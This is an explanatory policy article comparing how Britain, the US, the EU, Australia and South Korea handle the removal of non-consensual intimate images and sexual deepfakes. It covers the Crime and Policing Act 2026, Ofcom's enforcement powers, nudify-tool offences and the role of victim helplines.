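Britain's deadline is also 48 hours and has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires a platform to run "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" a reported picture in that time. Missing the deadline once therefore doesn't necessarily break the law, and the woman in Leeds can't enforce the deadline for her four pictures. If the company's system is bad, Ofcom can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Anyone who ignores Ofcom's formal decision about intimate images commits a crime.

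In other ways, the British rule is more generous to victims. It covers pictures that are "substantially the same" as the reported one, so a cropped or recoloured copy should count. It also applies to search engines, and it lets either the victim or someone acting for her report, so the Revenge Porn Helpline can keep sending notices.

The Act also makes it easier for a platform to refuse a removal request. It need not remove a picture if it considers that the picture isn't illegal intimate content, or that the person reporting it is neither the person shown nor acting for her. Ministers can add requirements for reports, including particular evidence, if people abuse the system, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). That should stop some false claims that would succeed in the United States, but a pornography site could then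 demand the identity documents that the helpline tells victims not to send.

The more ambitious part is meant to spare victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly. In May, Ofcom decided to recommend in its codes of practice that certain services use hash matching, with a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's, according to its *Statement* (2026). Ofcom expected the change to take effect in autumn 2026, and a service can choose another method that works equally well. Mortimer's claim that the Act mandates hashing and the sharing of hashes across the industry therefore overstates what is in force.

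Ministers must designate a register of intimate images, and after an evaluation they may require platforms to share hashes with it, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). As of early December, they don't appear to have designated one. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, told the House of Lords in April that ministers would most likely choose the Revenge Porn Helpline, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

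The helpline had worked for this result for two years. It gave evidence to the Women and Equalities Committee, whose recommendations the government mostly rejected. It then helped Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, write amendments, alongside the legal scholar Clare McGlynn, the charity Refuge, #NotYourPorn and the End Violence Against Women Coalition. Owen thanked survivors, McGlynn and Mortimer by name when the Lords accepted the final version, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). But the government removed a fine of £39,000 per day per account that the Lords had voted for, and Owen withdrew a further amendment requiring services to publish how much they remove within 48 hours. Levitt promised rules that would let Ofcom demand average removal times.

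The Act also uses the term "trusted flagger" for an organisation that can report on this basis, but a British minister designates it, and the role is unrelated to Article 22. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), ministers could require platforms to remove whatever is on the register, charge them fees for it and set penalties of up to £3 million. Fees would give the helpline a source of income besides its Home Office grant. But a charity whose register entries can force deletions would have much more power than a European trusted flagger, and the regulations would need a way to challenge wrong entries.

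### Sites abroad that ignore the law

The helpline wanted the register mainly because of overseas sites. British internet providers already block known child abuse material that a foreign site refuses to delete, but not intimate images of adults. Osborne Clarke says the designated flaggers will be able to report to internet access providers as well as platforms, which could eventually lead to blocking.

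This would work well against a site that exists to share stolen and fake nudes, but less well against a large pornography site with four illegal pictures among millions of legal ones. Because the connection is encrypted, an access provider can usually see which site a customer visits but not which page, so it would have to block the whole site or nothing. Blocking also affects only people in Britain who don't use a VPN, a service that makes them appear to be in another country. A victim's ex-partner who wants to see the pictures will get around the block, but her employer probably won't try to.

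Ofcom can already fine foreign services, but it can't easily collect the money. It fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025. 4chan refused to pay and was already suing Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom can also ask a British court to order payment or advertising companies to stop working with a service, which could matter more than a fine to a pornography site that makes money from British visitors. Ofcom may need such orders against many sites, since pornography sites didn't answer most of the notices HateAid sent them in 2025.

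### Punishing the maker and banning the tool

According to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026), it has been an offence in England and Wales since February 2026 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult or ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares the image. Baroness Owen led the campaign for this offence too, with survivors and support services. Parliament passed the law in June 2025, and ministers took almost eight months to bring it into force.

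The offence closes a gap, because a man could previously make fake nudes of a colleague for himself without committing a crime. But the colleague is unlikely to find out unless he shares them or police search his phone for another reason. Courts will be able to order a convicted person to destroy every intimate image he holds of the victim, but that part of the Crime and Policing Act had no start date when the official text was last updated. The Act also lets prosecutors bring sharing cases up to three years after the offence, which fixes the time-limit problem the committee complained about.

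Making or supplying a tool for creating such images has been an offence since 29 June 2026, punishable by up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that someone made or supplied the tool for that use. A defendant has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images. This matters to companies with general image generators, which can produce nudes without being designed to. The government rejected a separate offence of possessing a tool because most people use these tools on a website and don't legally possess them.

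American federal law has no similar ban. In its warning letters to the 12 nudify sites, the FTC accused them of breaking the removal rule, according to a template it published. A site could presumably satisfy the agency by adding a proper removal form and acting on requests, and keep generating fake nudes of women. Minnesota passed its own ban, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. In *nudify*, his Techdirt posts, Masnick (2026) calls such apps bad but argues that xAI has a good case because the Minnesota law is far too broad. A reasonable-steps defence like Britain's might have avoided some of that criticism. In the EU, amendments to the AI Act ban nudifier apps from December 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology site.

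These bans can work on companies with something to lose. In 2025 eSafety warned a British company behind some of the most popular nudify sites that it was breaking Australian rules on child abuse material. The company blocked Australian users but left its sites open to everyone else. Anyone with a decent computer can also run an open image model at home, which leaves the regulator no company to warn.

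### Does better law make helplines unnecessary?

There is a good argument that a direct legal right could replace helplines in the simplest cases. If a platform reliably deletes a fake nude within two days of a victim's own report, she doesn't need someone to write the notice for her. Large platforms are the most likely to do this, but they already removed much of what helplines reported. The two-day deadline will change least at sites that ignore all reports.

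| Who does it? | Australia | South Korea | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds more copies | Mostly the victim | State centre | Victim or charity | Victim or helpline |
| Writes to the platform | eSafety | State centre | Victim or someone she authorises | Victim or someone acting for her |
| Acts if the platform refuses | eSafety, by order | State reviewers, by blocking | FTC, by suing the company | Ofcom, against the company's systems |
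| Helps with distress and the police | Mostly other services | State centre | Charities | Charities |

South Korea shows that a government can take over most of a charity's casework if it is willing to pay for it. Demand there didn't fall after the state service opened, and the centre helped more people in 2024 than ever before. Similarly, in Britain, SWGfL founded the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2015 because Parliament had just made sharing intimate images without consent a crime, and people called to ask how to use their new legal right. Mortimer reports that only 4% of those who contact the helpline go on to tell the police. A right that depends on reporting to the police does little for the other 96% unless someone makes reporting easier or gets the picture removed without a police report.

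Some needs don't fit any of the four systems. The British government opened a call for evidence on 2 December about degrading images that current law may miss, including ones that aren't intimate, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026). Removing an image by a deadline doesn't compensate survivors for therapy or a lost job, and the End Violence Against Women Coalition responded that survivors also need better routes to civil redress.

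A state service would also struggle to do what the British groups did in the Lords. The government had rejected a set of proposals, and the groups got a good part of them into law anyway. Officials who answer to the minister could have taken the calls and sent the notices, but they couldn't have helped an opposition peer defeat their own department.
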